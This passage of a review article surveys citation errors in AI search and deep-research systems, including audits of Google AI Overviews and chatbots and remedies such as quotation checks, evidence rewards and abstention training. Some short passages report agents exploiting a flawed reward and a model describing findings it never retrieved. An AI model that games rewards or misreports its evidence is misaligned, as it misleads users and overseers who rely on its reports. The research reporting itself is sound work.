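An earlier wrong answer in the conversation can also affect the result. In a larger test without search, Nemotron answered 73% of questions correctly when it had passages containing the answer, but only 57% when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence. A rerun should therefore change only the evidence in the conversation.

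*CoSearch* (2026) describes a version of the test that runs after every search. The program moves any candidate page that contains the correct answer to the top of the results. It can only promote pages the search tool has already found, so it tests ranking and has no effect if the needed page is missing.

In the opposite experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) deleted every evidence page from BrowseComp-Plus and let six models search the remaining pages. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Without a search tool, they had answered 26.1% correctly. Searching among unhelpful pages therefore led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

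The figure of 26.1% also suggests a problem with tests that supply the page. In the rerun, a model may give the right answer because it remembered it this time, without using the page. The evaluator can check this by running the question several times with no evidence, or avoid the problem by asking about facts the model can't have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 new questions based on facts from the 90 days before its construction, and every tested model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory.

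In the 50-claim report, the evaluator could supply the right pages for the three retrieval errors and rerun the system. If the system then corrected two of the claims but misstated the page's content for the third, that claim would have had a synthesis problem as well as a retrieval problem, and only the rerun would have revealed the synthesis problem.

### Borderline cases

A near-miss page can make a retrieval error look like a synthesis error. For example, when the system presents the 2025 price on page B as the 2026 price, it can appear to have distorted page B by dropping the year. *SearchAuditor* (2026) has a category for relevant facts attached to the wrong target, which describes the mistake in the sentence but not whether the right fact was available. The third question resolves this because it is about the 2026 price, not the accuracy of the copying. If page B is the only retrieved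 page and gives only the 2025 price, this is a retrieval error. If page B also mentions that the price will rise by 200 euros for 2026, the system could have worked out the correct price of 2,490 euros, so this is a synthesis error.

Some cases can't be settled from the trace. *SearchAuditor* tells annotators to discard a run if the trace is incomplete, the reference answer is out of date, or the system's answer was right but worded differently. They also discard runs in which the decisive evidence never reached the trace for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the search tool returning nothing. Discarding this last group is reasonable for a study of the agent's decisions, but it removes some of the clearest retrieval errors. A study of both errors should keep those runs and list them separately.

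DeepHalluBench accepts a claim only if a single document supports it, so it could classify a correct calculation that needs several pages, such as the price rise of 200 euros, as a fabrication. The procedure above avoids this by testing the pages together. If the system had found only page B and still claimed a rise of 300 euros, that would be a retrieval error, because half of the necessary evidence was missing.

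The rule for BrowseComp-Plus can instead undercount retrieval failures, because it counts the evidence as found once the agent has retrieved a single gold page. A page about Idaho may contain the name of the state bird, but an agent has no reason to choose that name until other pages show that the question is about Idaho. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* found that in 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had retrieved only some of the gold pages, and concluded that the rule undercounts this model's retrieval failures.

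In the same study, GPT-4o answered 87.4% of the questions when it received only the gold pages and 87.5% when it received all the evidence pages, which suggests that the missing clues may not matter much. However, neither test included distractors. Choosing the right answer from about three pages is much easier than recognizing it among hundreds of search results, so this result probably understates how much an agent needs the other clues.

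The hardest errors to notice are in sentences that seem supported because they are vague. "The bicycle costs 2,290 euros", with a link to page B, seems supported when an evaluator reads it alone. But in an answer to a question about the 2026 price, it means that the 2026 model costs 2,290 euros, which page B doesn't support.

Splitting an answer into very small claims makes the problem worse. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer, so that a reader would think they were one person. Each fact checks out against Wikipedia on its own, so the paragraph gets a perfect score on FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy.

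*Molecular Facts* (2024) calls such claims "too atomic". It proposes rewriting each one to identify its subject unambiguously when read alone, while adding as little information as possible. The evaluator would check "The 2026 model costs 2,290 euros" instead of "The bicycle costs 2,290 euros".

The second condition matters as much as the first, because if the evaluator also added that the bicycle has a blue frame and is on sale in Germany, an accurate price page might fail only because it doesn't mention the color. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests testing whether missing context matters by checking the claim twice, once as written and once with all the relevant context. If the verdict changes, as it does when "2026" is added to the claim about page B, the original wording was too vague to check. Otherwise, the omission did no harm.

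## How often do current systems give unsupported answers, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Two 2026 audits of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, found that 11% and 53% of their content lacked support. The researchers asked different questions, compared the answers with different sets of pages, and used judges that differed in strictness. Choices like these affect every published figure on AI search. Most audits also give only a total, without showing whether the errors came from searching or writing.

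### Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis submitted 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into short factual claims and compared 98,020 claims with the text of the cited pages.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
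|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a page states |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m.; the pages give only the usual length and last year's end time |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024; one page gives 2024 and another 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the pages describe a flyby without an orbit |
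| Absent | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS; no page mentions AXS |

The last three rows make up 11.0% of all claims. Claims with conflicting sources are a borderline case because at least one page supports them. Without them, the figure is 9.6%.

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations for testing AI models, and 3,481 of them produced an overview. The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. HallOumi, a small claim-checking model, compared the statements with their cited pages and classified only 47.1% of the 12,175 it could check as supported. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited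 pages gave this advice.

Subject matter alone does not explain the difference. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, health had the highest support rate of the 19 subjects, at 94.8%, although this was based on only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were more complex and their judge was different. But question length explains little, because support rose only to 49.9% when they limited the analysis to single questions of up to 44 words.

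Another likely reason is that the two studies checked claims against different pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview, so a claim with the wrong link could still pass if another cited page supported it. Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to each statement, so they counted such misattributions as failures.

HallOumi was also stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54. It recognized 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct their result:

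corrected support = (observed support + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the observed 47.1%, this gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. Because the human sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be between 45% and 69%.

According to Agnoli and colleagues, the AI company Oumi used the same HallOumi classifier and found 67% of statements supported in an evaluation featured in *The New York Times* in April 2026. If HallOumi made errors at the same rates there, correcting for them would raise the figure to about 86%, close to the 89% in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Much of the apparent disagreement between those two evaluations could therefore come from the classifier's errors. The health study's figure would still be well below both.

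These percentages cover only claims that have a citation, whereas citation recall, as defined earlier, also counts uncited claims as failures. Counting the 4,996 uncited factual statements in the health overviews as failures lowers the observed support from 47% to 33%, or from 57% to about 40% after the correction. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

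Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The scores for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with the share of an overview's statements that were supported (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may have answered largely from its training, or written the answers first and looked for citations afterward. Mistakes by the two automated judges could also have hidden a real correlation. In any of these cases, a high rate of support would not have shown that the medical advice was good. Physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful content to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews contained some of it.

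### Chatbots and deep-research systems

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited a wider range of products through their public websites, as a user would. They asked 303 questions, of which 168 concerned public debates, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 27, 2025, so the models are now more than a year old.

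The method begins by splitting an answer into statements and collecting the pages it lists as sources. It then fills in two tables, or matrices, with one row per statement and one column per source. In the citation matrix, *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*. In the support matrix, *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the statement cites it. An LLM judge decides the entries of the support matrix. Two of the measures compare the matrices:

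citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ *C*ᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ *F*ᵢⱼ

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a page supporting the cited statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all pairs in which a source supports a statement that the answer cites. The table lists all eight measures, with their values for an example from the paper with seven statements and five sources.

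| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question leaves out one side | No |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer is also written with the highest confidence | No |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question | 6 of 7 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0 of 5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 6 |
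| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support all the supported statements | 3 of 5 |
| Citation accuracy | Citations that point to a supporting source | 4 of 7 |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting pairs that the answer cites | 4 of 10 |

Together, the two matrices can reveal misattribution. If a statement's row in the support matrix contains a 1, but not in the column of any source it cites, the right page was on the list and the answer linked to the wrong one. The judge checks each page separately, as in *Cited but Not Verified*, so a row of all 0s means only that no listed page supports the statement on its own. The matrices can't show whether such a statement is a synthesis error or a retrieval error.

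| System | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 10.5 | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com | 13.9 | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity | 18.8 | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 with search | 12.0 | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 with search | 34.9 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 23.9 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com ARI | 39.1 | 62.9% | 39.3% |
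| You.com Deep Research | 52.7 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30.1 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Some of these results are hard to accept at face value. Perplexity Deep Research made about six citations per answer (0.2 per statement), and 58% of them were accurate, which is three or four per answer. But only about seven statements per answer were relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, only about one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. The 58% and 97.5% figures can both be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

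The best result also needs caution. For GPT-5 Deep Research, the share of relevant statements (87.5%) and the share of those that are unsupported (12.5%) add up to exactly 100%. The same is true of You.com ARI, with 37.15% and 62.85%. The two measures are defined differently and need not add up to 100%, so there may be a mistake in the calculation or the table. The paper also gives two values for the citation accuracy of Gemini Deep Research, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The ranking is therefore less certain than the decimal places suggest, although many of the products appear to have low citation accuracy.

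### Counting answers instead of claims

Other audits count whole answers, which produces higher figures because one unsupported claim is enough for an answer to fail. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports both measures. It found that 11% of claims lacked consistent support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. If the failures had been spread at random, with 13 claims per overview, about 78% of overviews would have had one. The actual share was lower because the failures cluster in some overviews. In 205 overviews, more than half of the claims failed.

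*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest audit of AI news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC and other members. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

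According to an EBU press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. An answer could have both. Sourcing problems include missing attributions as well as unsupported claims.

Gemini raised the overall figure of 31% substantially. In their full report, the EBU and BBC found a significant sourcing problem in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each of the other assistants' answers. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so 31% doesn't describe any of the four well.

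In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced a program called SourceCheckup and tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support 50–90% of the answers. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to fully support nearly half of the answers but about 30% of the individual statements.

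An earlier, narrower test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University measured how well the AI search tools of early 2025 could identify a news article from an excerpt. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight tools excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These are not rates of unsupported claims, because the tools did not have to answer questions from the articles' content.

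### Which audits show the cause?

The audits differ in how finely they divide the failures.

| Audit | Unit | Failures it reports separately |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web 2* | Task | Synthesis errors, retrieval errors, dead or invented links, missing links |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Claim | Absent, contradicted, conflicting sources |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Statement and citation | No support from any listed source, inaccurate citations |
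| Agnoli and colleagues | Paragraph or bullet point | Unsupported, uncited |
| EBU | Answer | Sourcing, accuracy and other editorial problems |

Only *Mind2Web 2* labels errors as synthesis or retrieval errors, and it bases those labels on the cited pages alone. The news study of six chatbots classified wrong answers rather than unsupported claims, and *Cited but Not Verified* doesn't separate the two errors.

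Whether a claim is absent from the cited page or contradicted by it can help show if the error arose in retrieval or synthesis. A page that contradicts a claim usually contains information on the exact point, so the system probably had the right fact and misstated it. The claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon is an example. By this reasoning, the 2.7% of claims in AI Overviews that are contradicted by their cited pages are mostly synthesis errors, if the pages were right and had not changed since.

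The absent claims (7.0%) are harder to classify. The search may have found no page about Coachella's ticket seller, which would make the claim a retrieval error. Google may instead have retrieved such a page without citing it, or the seller's name may have come from the model's training data. Readers have more reason to worry about contradicted claims, since these conflict with the overview's own evidence, while absent claims may well be true. An audit that combines the two kinds can't show whether a system mostly leaves out evidence or mostly misstates it.

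### Pages that change or hide text

An auditor's software often reads a different version of a page from the one the system used. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, only 48.2% of the claims about climate were supported, by far the lowest share of any subject. Most of these searches were for weather forecasts or pollen counts. Google took the values from live data, and the researchers' software read the cited pages hours or days later, after the numbers had changed. Searches about school closings had the same problem. The researchers therefore regard their figure of 9.6% for absent and contradicted claims as an upper limit on real failures.

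A larger uncertainty comes from social media pages, which the researchers did not read. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit received 14.2% of the citations, and about 60% of the absent and contradicted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the overall failure rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. This is an extreme assumption, since many of the unread pages probably had nothing to do with the failed claims. A supporting video also wouldn't remove a contradiction with another cited page.

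Paywalls and blocked pages affect audits to different degrees. Fewer than 1% of the pages cited in the AI Overviews audit had a paywall, and the researchers kept the visible text of those pages, usually the headline and first paragraphs. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of their sources and left them out of calculations that needed the pages' text. A statement supported only by one of those pages would look unsupported.

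Agnoli and colleagues handled this problem by excluding 2,618 statements that had at least one unreadable page and no support from the readable ones. They still counted a statement as supported if a readable page was enough to support it. This rule removes possible failures but keeps every statement found to be supported, which can make a system look better. Counting all the excluded statements as unsupported would lower the observed support rate from 47% to 39%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56%.

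Software can miss text even on an accessible page, because many shopping and help pages put details in sections that open only when a visitor clicks on them. In a check of *Mind2Web 2*'s automated judge, four of the disagreements with a human evaluator arose because the software had missed text in such sections, where a person could find it and confirm the claim.

### How well do judges and people agree?

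Most large audits rely on an automated judge because there is too much checking for people to do. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, for example, needed about 80,000 comparisons of statements with sources. The table compares the judges' verdicts with human labels.

| Audit | Judge | Verdicts checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 | 98% agreement |
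| *Mind2Web 2* | o4-mini | 720 | 95% agreement |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi | 100 | 81% agreement |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 | Correlation of 0.62 |

These results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the judges. The 98% also comes from a sample with 20 claims for each of the five verdicts, whereas most real claims were clearly supported. When the researchers weighted the results to match the real mix, accuracy was 95.6%. People checked each verdict only against the references the judge had matched to the claim, so they could have missed support elsewhere.

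The judge's input can also be incomplete. In 100 overviews, the program that split the text into claims produced few faulty claims, but it missed 273 facts, about 17% of the total. The judge therefore never assessed roughly one fact in six in the study. The 11% figure would not change if unsupported facts were as common among the missed facts as among the rest, but nobody checked whether they were.

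*Mind2Web 2* went a step further by investigating who was wrong when the judge and a person disagreed. A human evaluator who knew the tasks well made 720 yes-or-no decisions about answers to 15 tasks. The judge reached a different verdict in 35 cases. An experienced developer of the judging programs then reviewed these cases with the evaluator:

- in 27 cases, the human evaluator had made the mistake
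- in three, the judge had been too strict or too lenient
- in four, the page had hidden the text in a collapsed section
- in one, two cited sources gave different years

Counting only the seven cases of judge error and hidden text as mistakes gives the judge an accuracy of 99.0%. This is probably somewhat too high, because the review covered only the disagreements and any mistake that the judge and the evaluator both made went unnoticed. The reviewer also came from the team that built the judge. Still, the human evaluator, who had to work through long answers and many pages, made at least 27 errors in 720 decisions, so disagreement with a single human label is weak evidence against a judge.

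Human labels are even less reliable when the claims are difficult. *DeepFact* asked doctoral-level experts to check claims in AI research reports on their own subjects. Each expert had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author article in the area and chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about. They labeled claims as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, using the wider literature as well as the cited sources.

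A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The false ones were genuine sentences altered to include realistic errors, such as reversed cause and effect, a dropped qualification or a changed citation. The experts knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

This result looks even weaker because four out of five test claims were unsupported. Someone who rejected every claim would have been right about 80% of the time, if both negative labels counted as correct. The experts must then have accepted many of the altered sentences. It seems easy to approve plausible text in a familiar field without finding the error.

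The same experts did much better as reviewers. In four further rounds, AI agents proposed verdicts with evidence, and the experts decided whether the agents' reasoning was better than the reasoning behind the existing label. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the claims again, but *DeepFact* concludes that experts are more reliable when they judge evidence than when they must find it themselves. The task was harder than checking whether one page supports one sentence, so the 60.8% doesn't apply directly to citation audits. It is more relevant to deciding whether the system failed to find a correct page that existed.

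### How often do people cite wrongly?

An error rate of zero is not a realistic standard, because human authors also cite sources that do not support their claims. For decades, researchers have checked statements in medical journals against the articles they cite. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even if the statement contains no quotation.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies with about 32,000 quotations or references and estimated that 16.9% of quotations were inaccurate. About half of these, or 8.0% of all quotations, had major errors. Accuracy had not improved significantly over time.

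Comparing the 11% for AI Overviews with the higher human rate is misleading because the AI Overviews audit accepted support from any page the overview cited, while studies of journals check the particular article cited for a statement. The health study, whose 43% is much higher than the human rate, is closer to the journal studies in subject and method, but it treats a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement and counts it as supported even if up to half of its sentences fail. Journal articles also make more technical claims than answers to patients, and their authors usually have months to check them.

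A fairer comparison would give people and AI systems the same questions and apply the same test to their citations. *Mind2Web 2* comes close. In its tests, people completed an average of 79% of each task with supported answers, compared with 54% for OpenAI Deep Research, the best system in the spring of 2025. People fully completed 54% of the tasks, while OpenAI Deep Research fully completed 28%. The gap is approximate because people worked on a sample of 30 tasks and the systems worked on all 120. People took an average of 18 minutes per task, more than twice as long as OpenAI Deep Research.

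## Which remedies work on which error?

A remedy can also serve as a test of what caused an error. If changing how the model writes its answers raises the share of supported claims while the search stays the same, some of the errors probably arose in the writing. If a better search tool raises that share with the same model, some probably came from the search.

### Two repairs for AI-Q

After tracing most of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs separately. One replaced the researcher's notes with text copied from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. The table shows the results on the 50 English-language tasks in DeepResearch Bench, with standard errors.

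| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both repairs raised recall by about 5 points without hurting report quality, but gains of this size could easily be due to chance. If the versions' results were independent, the standard error of the difference in recall would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or 5.7 points, for the extracts and 5.0 points for the instruction. The strongest result is the 6.5-point gain in precision from the extracts, which is 1.8 times its standard error. All three versions ran on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more conclusive. Recall also varies with the choice of tasks. The original AI-Q had a recall of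 58.7% on the 20 tasks used for tracing, which differs from its recall here by almost 6 points, more than the gain from either repair.

The extracts are a clearer test of what caused the errors than the instruction is. They came from the same kind of search as the notes, so any real gain from using them suggests that condensing the pages into notes had introduced errors. The instruction could also have prevented retrieval errors, by making the orchestrator leave out claims the search had found nothing for.

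In a second round of tracing, done with the instruction in place, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and citation problems fell from 70% of its errors to 60%. Combined with the recall figures for the 50 tasks, these shares imply that the orchestrator's citation problems fell from about 21 to 14 per 100 sentences, while its hallucinations stayed at about 9. The instruction seems to have reduced missing and incomplete links but not invented content.

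### Requiring quotations

Giving the orchestrator extracts is similar to collecting quotations before writing. A stricter method requires a quotation for every claim, but models don't always copy accurately. In *EVis+* (2026), a system for exploring geoscience data presented 1,338 passages as quotations from research papers. A program could match 92.7% of them to the papers, but only 24.1% were word for word, and 26.8% were paraphrases.

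Software can force a model to quote exactly. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer questions from supplied documents and follow each claim with a quotation. They compared asking for exact quotations, restricting the model's next words to those in the document, and replacing inexact quotations afterward with the closest matching passage.

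On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's score for quoting the right passage rose from 12.8 with the request alone to 55.1 with the restriction and 61.9 with the replacement. But the score for how similar the quotations were in meaning to the claims they were supposed to support fell from 56.6 to about 52. On biomedical questions, the restriction had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 12B, lowering its score for quoting the right passage from 28.8 to 20.8 but raising the similarity score from 69.4 to 76.1. An exact quotation proves that the words are in the source, but someone still has to check whether they support the claim.

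That check can catch claims that leave out their source's qualifications. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a rule that blocked publication until every quantitative claim had an exact quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source, and four were broader than the evidence.

Very short quotations can cut off the context that a claim needs. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.461 in one test with the smallest citable units and 0.564 with units four times as large.

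### Checking claims after writing

Checking a finished answer works well when the check finds evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It corrected all 33 when it then received evidence that ruled out the claim, but none when the check returned no information.

This suggests that checking works better on synthesis errors than on retrieval errors. A check can find the right page after a synthesis error because the search already retrieved it. If the first search missed the page, a second may miss it too, and the model may then leave its claim unchanged.

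A checking procedure therefore needs a rule for claims without evidence either way. Zhu and colleagues, who planted false documents in search results, describe one in which an agent searches for independent evidence on each important claim in a finished report. The agent keeps the claim if the evidence supports it, corrects it if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise qualifies or removes it.

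It also helps to separate the checker from the writer. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks mathematical proofs in statistics papers, uses one component to write a report on the results and another to check the report against the records. The checker found errors in every run. The major errors were statements the records did not support, such as a correction that no reviewer had proposed.

Human checkers can remove most of the remaining errors, but checking takes time. For *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on potential investments and found 84.2% fully supported. They made 29 corrections, after which two unsupported claims remained. Twelve of the corrections added qualifications to claims that were overstated or only partly supported, and eight removed or replaced unsupported claims.

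Automated checkers have the most trouble with citations that are nearly correct. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models on legal citations, including some that pointed to the right case but the wrong place in it. The models caught only 36.5–60.6% of these errors in court opinions and 51.5–82.7% in legal briefs. Models that caught more errors also tended to reject more correct citations. Corrections can introduce further problems. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that deep-research agents are unreliable when they revise reports over several turns.

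### Rewarding supported citations in training

Developers often train search agents by rewarding them only for a correct final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) added a reward for evidence. They split each training question into separate facts and rewarded the agent for each fact that met three conditions: the agent had named the people or things involved, its cited pages supported the fact, and other supported facts connected it to the final answer. Only correct answers earned this extra reward.

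To see the effect on evidence, they compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp questions that all three had solved. Each question contained about ten facts.

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported by cited pages | Accuracy on BrowseComp as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.8 | 6.2 | 20.5% |
| Reward for the answer only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 18.9% |
| Reward for the answer and evidence | 4.3 | 6.6 | 24.8% |

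Training for answers alone made the evidence worse, and the added reward more than reversed the loss. However, agents can exploit a poorly designed reward. When the researchers removed the requirement that facts connect to the final answer, a smaller agent learned to name people or things that fit isolated facts but were unrelated to the answer, and its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

A separate citation reward may not always be necessary. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter research agent whose training rewarded both the content of its reports and their citations. When the developers split one training run into two, one with the citation reward and one without, the results were comparable. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, most of DR Tulu's main conclusions still overstated the evidence. A conclusion can be unsound even when the individual claims behind it are supported.

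### Finding the right page

A retrieval error occurs when the search fails to give the model a page it needs and the model answers anyway, so a remedy can address either problem. Better ranking makes the needed page more likely to reach the model. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), reranking the top 50 results of each search for the model gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by a fifth, from about 57% to 69%, and reduced the number of searches by 11%. However, another model has to read all 50 results for every search, and the later results help less. Increasing the number of reranked results from 10 to 20 raised accuracy by 6.8%, while increasing it from 20 to 50 added only 2.2%.

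*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) suggests that reranking too many pages at once can make the reranker less accurate, because the input becomes very long. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages that remain after reranking are more misleading than those in an ordinary ranking. Better ranking could therefore reduce the number of missed pages but make the model more likely to answer when a page it needs is still missing.

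Revising the query can help only if the needed page exists, and agents may stop too soon to find it. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested agents on searches in which repeated copies of a claim filled the top results. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of runs with one copy, but in only 20–31% with eight.

### A search tool that can report a miss

Most search tools return their top results even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (*Search Engines Never Say No*, 2026) tested what happens when the tool instead reports that it found nothing reliable. They took a collection of 21 million passages and removed the Wikipedia articles needed to answer each of 557 questions. The table shows how often six models declined to answer 257 of these questions under three conditions: with an ordinary search tool, with an added instruction to answer "unknown" if there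 was no supporting evidence, and with a tool that reported every miss.

| Model | Ordinary tool | Added instruction | Tool reports the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 19.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 33.5% | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 24.9% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 2.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | Not tested | 0.8% |

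When the tool reported a miss, the Qwen models gave almost no wrong answers. Haiku needed a stronger message. It declined 69.6% of the time when the tool also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A mild warning above the usual results had almost no effect.

Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory, and the instruction worked better than the tool's message for both. But it mainly removed Opus's correct answers. The share Opus answered correctly from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while the share of wrong or hedged answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The retrieved pages did not support those correct answers, so a system that promises citations should not have presented them as sourced facts, but a user who only wanted the right answer would have been worse off without them.

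Search-R1, a small model trained to search with rewards for correct answers, searched more after the reports but still answered. In 72% of its wrong answers after such a report, its reasoning described findings it had never retrieved.

These results assume a tool that always detects when the answer is missing. The researchers also tested realistic detectors with Qwen3-8B. A language model that checked whether each passage answered the question was the best at detecting missing answers. It refused at least one search for 61% of the unanswerable questions in the set shown above, but also for 28% of the answerable ones. If 20 of 100 questions had no answer in the collection, it would correctly refuse a search for about 12 of them and wrongly refuse one for about 22 of the other 80. Less aggressive detectors wrongly refused fewer searches but missed more of the unanswerable questions.

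### Training models to decline

Rewarding only correct answers also discourages models from declining to answer, because a refusal gets no more reward than a wrong answer. *EchoSpec* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 47% of unanswerable questions before such training and only 3–14% after 100 steps of it.

A small reward for declining can lead a model to decline almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a model of the same size 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. When they trained the model this way from scratch, it declined 99.9% of the questions.

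They then made the reward depend on the difficulty of the question:

reward for declining = 1 − *p*ᵞ

Here *p* is how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. Lower values of γ reduce the incentive to decline. With γ = 0.2, the chance of a correct answer must be below about 25% for declining to earn a higher reward than answering. A further adjustment lowers the reward whenever the model declines more often than expected.

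With this setting and some preliminary training on examples, the model answered 52.9% of the questions correctly and declined 19.2%. Without a reward for declining, it answered 55.2% correctly and declined 1.2%. The reward therefore reduced wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per 100 questions, with about two fewer correct answers. The test measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the retrieved pages supported them.

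How often a model declines also depends on the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Gemma declined 32 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant and the supplied text did not settle the question. When a user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss declined 41 points more often, perhaps because it could not confirm the claim as asked.

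### Is the cause the architecture or the model?

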